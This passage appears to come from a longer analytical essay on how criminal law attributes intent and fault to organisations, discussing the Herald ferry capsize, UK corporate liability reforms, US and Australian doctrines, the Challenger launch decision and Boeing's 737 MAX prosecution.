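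The captains' evidence may mean that the danger was hard to see, which would give the company some excuse. Or it may mean that nobody saw the danger because the company had never given anyone the job of looking for it. The Law Commission noted that this evidence could even have helped to show that no one in the company had thought about the risk. The request for a warning light suggests that at least one captain was uneasy about the doors, though it doesn't show that any of them foresaw the ship capsizing.

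Under the identification rule, a large company could spread responsibility so widely that prosecutors couldn't find one senior person who was guilty, so poor management could help it avoid conviction. The Herald Families Association, which represented bereaved relatives, complained that a board could protect itself by making none of its members responsible for safety. The Law Commission knew of only four manslaughter prosecutions of companies in English history, and only one conviction. OLL Ltd, in effect a one-man business, was convicted in 1994 after four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip. Its managing director was plainly its mind, so his conviction automatically made the company guilty too.

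### How Parliament repaired the law

The Law Commission proposed judging the company's own conduct, as one can with negligence, instead of looking for a guilty mind. Its proposed offence required "management failure", a failure to ensure safety in the way a company manages or organises its activities. This is a form of organisational fault, meaning fault in how a company is run.

The Commission illustrated the idea with a lorry driver who kills someone by driving dangerously. Her bad driving alone isn't a management failure. But if she was exhausted because the company made her work very long hours, or let her work them for overtime pay without checking, the company may be at fault. The fact that she caused the crash wouldn't then excuse the company, because a company that relies on staff never making mistakes should expect some deaths. The Commission thought a jury could probably convict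 in the ferry case, since the company had no safe system for the doors.

Parliament adopted a version of this in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect. Jurors may consider whether the organisation's attitudes, policies and accepted practices encouraged breaches of health and safety law or led people to tolerate them.

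Unlike the Commission's proposal, the Act also requires that the way *senior management* ran the organisation's activities be a substantial element in the breach. It defines senior managers as people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of those activities, or in actually running them.

Critics objected that this test partly restores the advantage large companies had under the identification rule, since they can leave safety to people below the senior level. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical in 2011, was a small firm with a single director. But the test is much less demanding than the identification rule, because jurors can consider what senior managers did as a group and needn't find one who is personally guilty. Also, when a company leaves safety to people without the authority to deal with it, senior managers have usually chosen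 to organise it that way.

The ferry company would probably be convicted under the 2007 Act. Its directors gave no orders about the doors and put nobody in charge of safety, and both omissions look like substantial elements of what went wrong. The defence could still have used the captains' evidence, and the lack of criticism from other lines, to argue that the company's conduct didn't fall *far* below the standard. The trial might have been close, but it would have been about how the company ran its ferries.

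The identification rule lasted longer for other crimes. Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability* (2022) quotes the Law Commission's 2010 remark that the rule can make it "impossibly difficult" to convict large companies with devolved management. In 2022 the Law Commission gave the government ten options for reform, the first of which was to keep the rule unchanged.

Parliament widened the group of people whose crimes can make a company guilty. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting, if a senior manager committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* dates this change to 26 December 2023. The same Act moved closer to organisational fault by making large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud by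 their staff, unless they had reasonable procedures against it.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then extended the senior-manager rule to every criminal offence. Section 250 has been in force since 29 June 2026 and, according to Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, replaces sections 196 to 198 of the 2023 Act. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is guilty too. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that "senior manager" covers anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them, whatever their job title.

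The manager in *Tesco v Nattrass* ran one shop out of hundreds, so even he might not qualify. Some of the managers who made jokes about the warning light might. But section 250 would have done little for the ferry prosecution, because it still depends on an individual who has committed the whole offence, and nobody senior had. (It may add nothing to cases of careless killing anyway, since the 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter as an offence for companies.)

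Under the new rule, a company can also be convicted when its own intent differed from its manager's. It can be liable even when it is the victim of the senior manager's crime, and having tried to prevent offences is no defence, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). In 1944, a court had already convicted a company of filing false tax returns that two of its officials wrote to hide their fraudulent sale of its goods. Similarly, if an executive forged an AI developer's safety test results, the developer would be guilty under section 250 even if she had fooled everyone else there, provided that the forgery was a crime and fell within the scope of her authority.

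### The American rule

US federal courts usually hold a company liable for an employee's offence, whatever the employee's rank, if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this vicarious rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had given illegal rebates to a sugar company. A company can be convicted even if its policy forbade the offence. In 1972 an appeal court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier, although his superiors had told him not to.

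English judges have occasionally applied something similar. In a 1994 case, employees of a ready-mixed concrete company disobeyed their managers' express instructions and made agreements that a court had banned. The House of Lords still held the company liable, and treated its compliance system only as grounds for a lighter penalty.

This rule would have made it easier to convict the ferry company. Prosecutors would have needed only one guilty employee, of any rank, and Turner had not thrown out the case against the assistant bosun or the chief officer. The benefit requirement fits the chief officer better than the assistant bosun, who was asleep in his cabin, because the chief officer went to the bridge partly so that the ship could leave on time. If a jury had found the chief officer guilty of manslaughter, the company would have been guilty too.

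But the company would have been guilty for the wrong reason. It could have been convicted even if the board had written excellent orders and fitted warning lights, and the chief officer had ignored them. Under the vicarious rule, a company that organised itself badly is as guilty as one that had a bad employee. In another English shipping case, Lord Keith thought it would be surprising if Parliament had wanted to make a shipowner a criminal whenever a cabin steward forgot to close a porthole. American prosecutors are supposed to correct for this problem by considering a company's compliance efforts before charging it, but that leaves the moral distinction to their discretion.

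### Adding up what employees know

Some American courts have gone further and combined the knowledge of several employees, under what is called the doctrine of collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but this bank didn't report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance as a result.

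The bank's offence also had to be wilful, and adding up facts doesn't show that a person or company meant to break the law. The judge allowed the jury to find wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference, as an institution, to its duties. Most of the blame seems to have come from this indifference, since a bank that splits up a reporting duty by accident is less culpable than one that has been warned and doesn't care.

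Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein made a related criticism in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), arguing that the decisions cited for the doctrine are better understood as cases of wilful blindness, in which a company avoided learning something it had reason to suspect. In 2010 the federal appeal court in Washington refused to let a jury combine innocent pieces of knowledge from employees who might never have spoken to each other to find that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Otherwise, a company could be guilty of knowing fraud even though everyone in it was honest and nobody could have spotted the falsehood.

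The ferry's loading officers knew that they left the vehicle deck before the doors closed. Its captains knew that they couldn't see the doors, and some managers knew that ships had sailed with them open. Put together, this means the company knew that a ship could put to sea with her doors open without the captain realising it. It is less clear that the company knew she would capsize. If the captains' evidence was true, perhaps nobody had thought of that, and combining what people know can't produce a belief that none of them has.

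Collective knowledge is fairest when the company should have brought the pieces together. The ferry managers had the reports and the captain's memo, so they didn't need an elaborate system for sharing information. They needed to read what they had and take it seriously. (At OpenAI in 2026, different teams held different parts of the relevant knowledge.)

### Corporate culture and systems in Australia

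Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company can have the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can show this through the board or a senior manager, but they can also rely on the company's culture. They can show that the culture directed, encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines "corporate culture" as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the company generally or in the part where the offence happened.

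For offences of negligence, the Code allows a court to add together the conduct of any number of employees, which Turner refused to do. Poor supervision, or poor systems for passing information to the people who need it, can be evidence of negligence. If the Code had governed the ferry trial, the case for negligence would have been strong. Recklessness would have been harder to prove, because prosecutors would have had to show a culture that tolerated the offence itself, not just a general lack of care. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions, so it is hard to know how a court would have applied that distinction.

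Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has drawn on these provisions to develop an account of corporate states of mind, which she calls "systems intentionality" (Bant 2022, *Catching the corporate conscience*). On her view, a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. A court can work out what the company intended from what its systems are set up to do, without finding a director who had the same intention. This resembles French's decision structure, but also counts settled practice alongside written policy.

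Her idea reached Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College recruited students who paid for their courses with government loans. It knew that recruiters might sign up people who were unsuitable or didn't understand the debt, and it had two safeguards: it checked new students before finalising their enrolment, and it withdrew inactive students before they owed anything. The college removed both to increase its profits. All the judges held that it had acted unconscionably. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the court held that the college's intention could be inferred from the way it had designed the system. Finding intent in the company's systems didn't protect the chief executive, who was liable as an accessory.

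Two of the judges, Gordon and Edelman, cited Bant's model in separate reasons, according to the University of Western Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. Justice Gordon wrote that a corporate system "can be understood as a manifestation of corporate intentionality" (quoted by Macpherson Kelley). This is significant support, but the university's page is Bant's own account of her influence, and two judges' reasons don't make her model the rule of the whole court. The case was also a civil one about unfair dealing, so it doesn't show that a court would use the model to convict a company of manslaughter. Bant (2025) has since applied the model to groups of companies in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, suggesting that a shared system will typically reveal the parent company's state of mind.

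The college removed safeguards it already had, so its aim is fairly easy to infer. The ferry company had never had warning lights, and a safeguard may be missing only because nobody thought of it. That was roughly the position in 1983. But refusing a safeguard after a warning is much more like removing one, and by 1986 managers had refused captains' requests for the lights while the company was still telling staff to get ships away early.

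Even so, the system shows only that the company wanted its ships to depart promptly and was consistently willing to leave the doors unchecked. It doesn't show that the company intended them to sail with open doors, and nobody would have been pleased to hear that one had. Whether the company was reckless depends on whether it was aware of the danger to life, and the captains' evidence makes that doubtful. Bant's model is better for identifying an organisation's aims than its beliefs about a risk that nobody had put in writing.

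### The five questions

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* The standing orders left out the doors and allowed the captain to treat silence as a report that the ship was ready. A company guide also gave the loading officer duties that conflicted at departure. The managers' refusals of the warning light were decisions too, although they look more like remarks scribbled on a memo.
2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* It served leaving on time, or earlier. When the three minutes needed to watch the doors close got in the way of departure, officers gave up watching.
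3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* Some knew that ships had sailed with open doors, and several knew that captains wanted a light. They were at least negligent. The evidence falls short of showing that they foresaw a capsize and accepted the risk.
4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* Sheen found no sign that the directors had thought about safety orders at all. They should have asked which director was responsible for safety, and how a captain could tell that his ship was ready for sea.
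5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* The captain could have refused to sail until somebody confirmed that the doors were shut, though he was following an approved system. The senior master, who coordinated the ship's several captains, could have changed that system, and the managers ashore could have fitted the lights. The board could have ordered either.

Most of the blame therefore belongs to the company and the people who ran it from shore. The assistant bosun was at fault for sleeping through his call, but in any large fleet someone will sometimes be asleep when he is needed, and it had already happened at this company.

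Of the legal rules, Bant's comes closest to recognising an organisation's intent as distinct from its managers' intent. Under it, a court can look for the company's aim in what the company set up and kept going, whether or not any manager shared that aim. The Australian culture provisions are the closest equivalent in a criminal statute. The 2007 Act would probably have produced the fairest verdict on the ferry company, but under it a jury decides whether the company was grossly negligent, not what it intended. Section 250 is the furthest from recognising a separate company intent, because the guilty mind it attributes to a company is always a senior manager's.

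## The Challenger launch: safety engineers and managers with different aims

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) attributes the accident to a leaking joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, where rubber O-ring seals failed to hold back hot gas. Unlike the ferry captains, who testified that the danger of sailing with open doors had never occurred to them, engineers had spent an evening before the launch arguing about this joint.

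Two organisations took part in the decision. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, designed and built the boosters. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised that work and reported to more senior NASA officials, who gave final permission to launch.

### The evening of 27 January

Thiokol's engineers learned that afternoon that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) by morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease behind it, which Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described as black like coal.

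Each joint had two rings, the second as a backup. At ignition the first ring had to move into a gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder, and Boisjoly compared using it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. Bench tests suggested that the backup ring would keep its contact for the first 170 milliseconds, but the engineers had much less confidence in it after that. Boisjoly feared that the cold would slow the first ring so much that the backup could no longer seal the joint if the first ring failed.

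The main teleconference began at about 8:45 pm, with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Few data supported this. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and had been trying to get better data since October. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the damage on the colder flight was much worse.

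Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, did not accept Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He told the commission that he might have used some of those words, but that his point was procedural, because Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it.

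Thiokol's managers then asked to go off the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

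At about 11 pm, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out the company's revised recommendation to launch. Thiokol said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. It argued that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal the joint if the first didn't. A NASA manager asked for other comments, and nobody on the call offered any.

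The officials who gave the final permission heard none of this. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had decided not to report it to his own superiors. Late that night the two men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, about bad weather affecting the booster recovery ships, but didn't mention the O-rings. The launch director later told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known.

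### Did the managers gamble?

On one reading, managers knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, so more flights meant more income. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position and recommended the launch at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this.

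In 1978 a Marshall engineer warned in a memo that a proper seal for the joint was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", but NASA kept the design. In July 1985, after unusually bad damage to the joint, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves or waives a safety problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

The managers had very little to gain from a gamble, which counts against this reading. Early that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, and losing a shuttle would harm the schedule more than a delay. Even if Mulloy feared a wait until April, he would hardly have preferred a serious chance of disaster. He and the others more likely thought the chance was very small.

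In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the decision to launch as a result of the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation come to accept departures from what they originally expected because each is only slightly worse than one they have already judged safe. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had expected a typical case of misconduct but changed her mind after reading the original documents.

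Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that it had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Engineers studied the damage, found what looked like a local cause, and judged the joint safe to fly. Later flights often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm the judgment. When damage appeared again, they repeated the process, starting from what they had accepted last time. From the tenth mission onwards, more than half the flights had some damage to these joints. The invented AI developer's run of releases could have made unfinished tests seem acceptable in the same way. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that other preconditions of past disasters are present in the technology industry, such as relentless rush work and weak internal controls.

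In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan also argues that the danger could stay hidden without anyone concealing it, because dividing an organisation into levels, specialisms and sites keeps people from knowing what others know. She calls this structural secrecy. While Thiokol's line was on mute, NASA staff couldn't hear the engineers objecting, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other two sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch.

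The temperature data support her to some extent. Of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, only four had damaged O-rings, while every colder launch had some damage, according to extracts from the commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Thiokol and NASA already had these figures, but nobody compared all the flights until investigators did so after the accident. Anyone who looked only at the flights with O-ring damage would notice that one was at 75°F and doubt that temperature mattered. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch missed the pattern too, so managers' willingness to gamble doesn't explain why it was overlooked.

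Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules is weaker. A NASA document required project offices to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall hadn't done so. On the afternoon before the launch, NASA also asked managers to call if the cold caused any problems. But Mulloy thought that Thiokol's new recommendation had resolved the problem, and that resolving it was his job. NASA's reporting requirements were spread across many documents, with little agreement about which ones applied. So he may have broken a rule about the constraint without thinking he was hiding anything.

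### Who is to blame on each reading

If the managers knowingly traded safety for schedule, they were reckless and deserve most of the blame. If Vaughan is right, they were mistaken, and more of the blame belongs to the organisation that taught them what to regard as normal. She traces some of the pressure to the senior NASA officials and politicians who had promised routine, economical flights. She accepts that people should answer for the harm they cause, but doubts that punishing them prevents the next accident, since their replacements will face the same goals and habits.

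Her reading doesn't excuse everyone, because ignorance can be negligent. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Managers who knew could be blamed for recklessness, but those who only should have known could be blamed only for negligence.

Vaughan seems right about the years before the launch, but less so about the last evening. By then some engineers who had accepted the earlier damage no longer thought the situation normal, and had said so to Thiokol's four managers. The managers also knew that the launch would go beyond all previous experience. They might still have misjudged the danger. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected further damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe. NASA had decided in 1982 that the second ring was not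 a dependable backup, but most of the problem reports still listed it as one. If the managers believed those reports, they may have known of a risk to the rings but not of the risk to the crew. The captains' evidence raised the same doubt about the ferry company.

If the managers did realise that the crew might die, thinking the risk worth taking wouldn't excuse them, because people can be reckless without believing that they are acting badly.

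### How one organisation can hold opposed aims

Richard Cyert and James March described the ordinary form of this conflict in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a company as a coalition of people who have different goals and never fully agree on how to rank them. Each department looks after its own goal, and managers attend to one goal at a time, usually when something has gone wrong with it. A factory speeds up after complaints about late deliveries, and later slows down after complaints about quality. The contradiction can last for years, as long as the two demands seldom arrive together and the company has time and money to spare.

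On 27 January, the engineers reopened a safety question while NASA was preparing for a launch. The formal review of the shuttle's readiness, almost two weeks earlier, had raised no problem with the boosters. As head of engineering and a member of management, Lund had to consider both safety and the launch. Mason's remark about hats may only have meant that somebody had to decide when the data didn't settle the matter, and Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear their engineers and then decide. But if the vice-president of engineering stops judging as an engineer, nobody in the final discussion speaks for engineering.

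NASA did have a separate safety staff, but nobody thought to invite any of them to the teleconference. At Marshall the head of safety and reliability reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and related work, and another a tenth. The engineers were therefore doing the work of a safety unit without the authority of one. (NASA afterwards created a safety office whose head reports directly to the agency's Administrator.)

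Cyert and March explain how opposed aims can coexist, but not when giving in to one of them is a failure by the organisation's own standards. Pettit's work on weakness of will in groups is more helpful on this point. A person is weak-willed if she judges that she should do something and then doesn't do it. Pettit argues that a group can fail in the same way when it reaches a judgment by its own procedure and its members don't act on it because they have other inclinations. The three employees in his example would fail in this way if they decided to buy the safety guard by judging the reasons for it, but never placed the order because each privately opposed buying it.

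Thiokol failed to act on its own standard when it recommended launching, though perhaps without noticing that it had dropped that standard. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was safe to fly, so inconclusive data meant not launching. Mason testified that in the caucus the managers considered tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed, a point that hadn't come across clearly earlier. New evidence is a good reason to revise a judgment, but Thiokol admitted in its final recommendation that the data were inconclusive. Lund told the commission that the company had slipped into trying to prove that the booster *wouldn't* work, and that he realised this only days later.

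### Three ways to read intent from a conflict

When a safety unit and a production unit disagree, an investigator can look for the organisation's intent in its stated policy, in the final decision, or in which side usually prevails.

By its stated policy, NASA intended to fly only when contractors had shown that their equipment was ready. The policy matters because it is what NASA told its staff, its astronauts and the public, and critics can judge NASA by it. But if the policy alone determined what NASA intended, NASA could disown any launch that broke it. French's account would allow this if it counted only written policy.

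The decision that prevailed is better evidence of what people were willing to do, and Kilminster signed the reasons for it and faxed them to NASA that night. It is mainly evidence about the managers who made it. It can mislead as evidence of the organisation's intent, since one decision may result from an error or from one forceful person. It is also unclear whose decision this was. Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers, but the senior NASA officials who approved the launch didn't know about the disagreement, so their approval doesn't show that they chose schedule over safety.

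A pattern over time is the hardest of the three to fake. The six waivers are part of one. So is management's failure, according to the Rogers Commission, to recommend redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle while the joint remained unfixed. But simply counting launches would exaggerate how often other aims prevailed over safety. The engineers had agreed to launch on most of those flights, and Vaughan says that Thiokol's recommendation against launching was unprecedented. A fair count would include only real disagreements, including those in which safety took priority. On 27 January itself, NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds.

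NASA seems to have respected limits it had already written down and given much less weight to a new danger that engineers couldn't yet measure. The launch director said he would have expected a 53°F limit to be in the launch criteria, and would have obeyed it. NASA's settled aim was therefore to keep flying unless someone could point to a limit or prove a danger. This was less sinister than gambling with the crew's lives, but it didn't match NASA's stated policy.

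The pattern is the best guide to an organisation's intent, then, and the individual decision is the best guide to its managers'. Both need the policy as a standard for judging what counts as a departure. A new organisation may have no pattern yet, in which case an investigator has to rely on the other two and be less confident. (Safety and product staff at OpenAI have also wanted different things.)

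### The five questions

The commission took testimony from both sides of the teleconference and obtained the charts and the fax. Vaughan later drew on more than 200,000 documents from the commission's archive to challenge its conclusions. Outsiders rarely learn this much about a company, and this evidence is enough to answer most of the five questions.

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* Contractors had to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, and a launch constraint barred flight unless someone waived it. No launch criterion set a minimum temperature for the joint. Thiokol formally recommended against the launch, and about two hours later formally recommended it.
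2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* It served continued flight, with damage to the O-rings treated as acceptable if it stayed close to what earlier flights had survived.
3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* Thiokol's four managers knew that their engineers objected, and overruled them. Mulloy and Reinartz knew about the original recommendation but not that the engineers still opposed the launch after the caucus. Although McDonald was still arguing with them in person, Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, knew of no objection. The testimony can't settle how likely Thiokol's managers thought a disaster was.
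4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* The inquiry is least helpful here. Thiokol's directors don't appear in the commission's account of the decision. They should have asked who could overrule the engineers on a question of safety, and whether that person was also responsible for keeping NASA happy. NASA had no board, and the nearest equivalent was its senior officials. Moore had heard about damage to both rings on one flight in 1985, and accepted an assurance that a higher pressure in leak tests would largely cure it. The higher pressure was probably making the damage worse. He should have asked whether anyone had already tried it, since they had.
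5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* Mulloy and Reinartz could have delayed the launch or told Aldrich about the dispute. Aldrich and Moore could have stopped it, but didn't know that they had a reason to. Boisjoly and Thompson could only object, which they did. Thiokol's four managers had both the knowledge and the power, because Hardy had already said that he wouldn't launch against their advice. They needed only to repeat their first recommendation.

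## Boeing and Uber: prosecutions that reached employees first

Nobody faced criminal charges over *Challenger*. American prosecutors did bring charges after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. They charged Boeing and only one of its employees, a technical pilot, but the company never stood trial. In the Uber case, they charged only the woman in the driver's seat.

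### What Boeing didn't tell the regulator

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. The MAX's larger engines made the nose rise during a sharp, fast turn, a manoeuvre done in certification tests but not on normal passenger flights. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser near the tail.

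According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing, MCAS could at first activate only at high speed, between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, so the software could also activate around take-off and landing. Boeing told the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided whether the aircraft was airworthy about this change, but not the separate FAA group that decided how much extra training pilots needed. The training group still thought that MCAS worked only in extreme turns and agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, so the manuals and training materials for pilots didn't mention it either.

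Boeing had a lot of money at stake in the training decision. Pilots could complete the cheaper course, "Level B", in a few hours on a tablet, while "Level D" required a full-flight simulator. One of Boeing's stated objectives was for the aircraft to require no training above Level B.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both accidents a single faulty sensor activated MCAS when it wasn't needed, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* (2022).

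### A company's deceit, in two pilots

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain terms. Boeing admitted that it had deceived the FAA's training group through two of its technical pilots, Mark Forkner and his deputy. According to the agreement, both were acting within their jobs and partly for Boeing's benefit, as the American rule on vicarious liability requires.

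The main evidence was a chat from November 2016, in which Forkner wrote after a simulator session that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His deputy replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Boeing admitted that from then on both men knew the FAA was working from outdated information, and that they hid this. Forkner twice told the training group to delete MCAS from its report, saying that it operated outside normal flying conditions.

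The prosecutors did not require an independent monitor at Boeing. One of their reasons was that the misconduct was neither widespread nor "facilitated by senior management". Another was that other Boeing staff had told the airworthiness group about the change, which is evidence against a company-wide plan to keep it secret.

But the remedies for which the agreement gives Boeing credit don't fit a problem confined to two pilots. Boeing's engineers had reported to its business units, and the company made them report to the chief engineer instead. It also brought together safety work that had been scattered across the company. The penalty of $243.6 million matched what Boeing thought it had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the benefit of the deceit went to the company. (Boeing also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead.)

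The aim of keeping training cheap was Boeing's own. In 2014 Forkner wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing it tens of millions of dollars. The aim was lawful, and Boeing could have pursued it honestly by telling the training group everything and arguing that Level B was still enough. So if Forkner did conceal the change, he intended the deceit, whereas Boeing intended cheap training. That doesn't clear the company, because a company can make it likely that somebody will do a certain thing without choosing who, as in Pettit's analogy of the boiling flask. Making one person responsible both for protecting a very valuable regulatory decision and for telling the regulator facts that might overturn it comes close to doing that.

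### The acquittal

Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud later in 2021. According to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, a jury acquitted him on all counts on 23 March 2022. The trial lasted less than four days, and the jury deliberated for less than two hours.

The central question at trial was whether Forkner had known about the change. A senior Boeing engineer testified that he had confirmed it when Forkner phoned to ask. The defence replied that there was no email, memo or other record of the call. A Boeing test pilot testified that what Forkner saw in the simulator was a malfunction, which he had reported at the time. The defence also showed that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's team a document describing the old version of MCAS. One juror described the affair as a "corporate and regulatory failure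 of communication", according to Flying.

An acquittal shows only that the prosecutors didn't prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. But if the defence was right and neither pilot knew, Boeing admitted to a deceit that nobody committed, since it couldn't have deceived the FAA through two people who were themselves mistaken. The engineers knew what MCAS did and the pilots knew what the training group believed, but nobody compared the two. Even under the doctrine of collective knowledge, it would be hard to call this fraud. It might still be gross negligence, because a company whose teams deal with separate parts of a regulator ought to check that their accounts of the aircraft agree.

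The trial didn't explore how far managers' instructions to minimise training had influenced Forkner's team, or how Boeing had missed the flaws in MCAS. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, called Forkner a scapegoat and agreed with his acquittal, but thought he was "certainly not innocent".

### How the criminal case ended

The case against the company continued for four more years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. This accusation of organisational fault didn't depend on what any pilot knew. A few months earlier, an expert panel reviewing Boeing for the FAA had conducted more than 250 interviews and reported a "disconnect" between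 senior management and other staff on safety culture.

Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but the judge rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case in a settlement worth $1.1 billion, as Richer reported in *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department over deadly 737 Max* (2025). As part of the settlement, Boeing promised the families another $444.5 million. According to the agreement, Boeing's anti-fraud controls were inadequate at the time of the offence, but the U.S. Department of Justice credited the company with considerable improvements since.

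The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he disagreed with the dismissal, as the Spanish blogger Wicho reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025). Some of the families appealed. An appeal court ruled against them on 31 March 2026 and on 22 May refused to rehear the case.

No court ever tried Boeing for the crashes, which killed 346 people. The company was charged with misleading an agency, though in 2022 the judge held that the deceit had directly harmed relatives of the dead and that they counted as victims of the crime.

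### What Boeing's directors didn't ask

The 2021 agreement hardly discusses the board, except to note that Boeing created a permanent board committee on safety after the offence. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let the main claim proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

The claim rested on the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must then take notice of what it reports. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up and consciously ignore it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job. The same court applied the duty to product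 safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The manufacturer's board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety.

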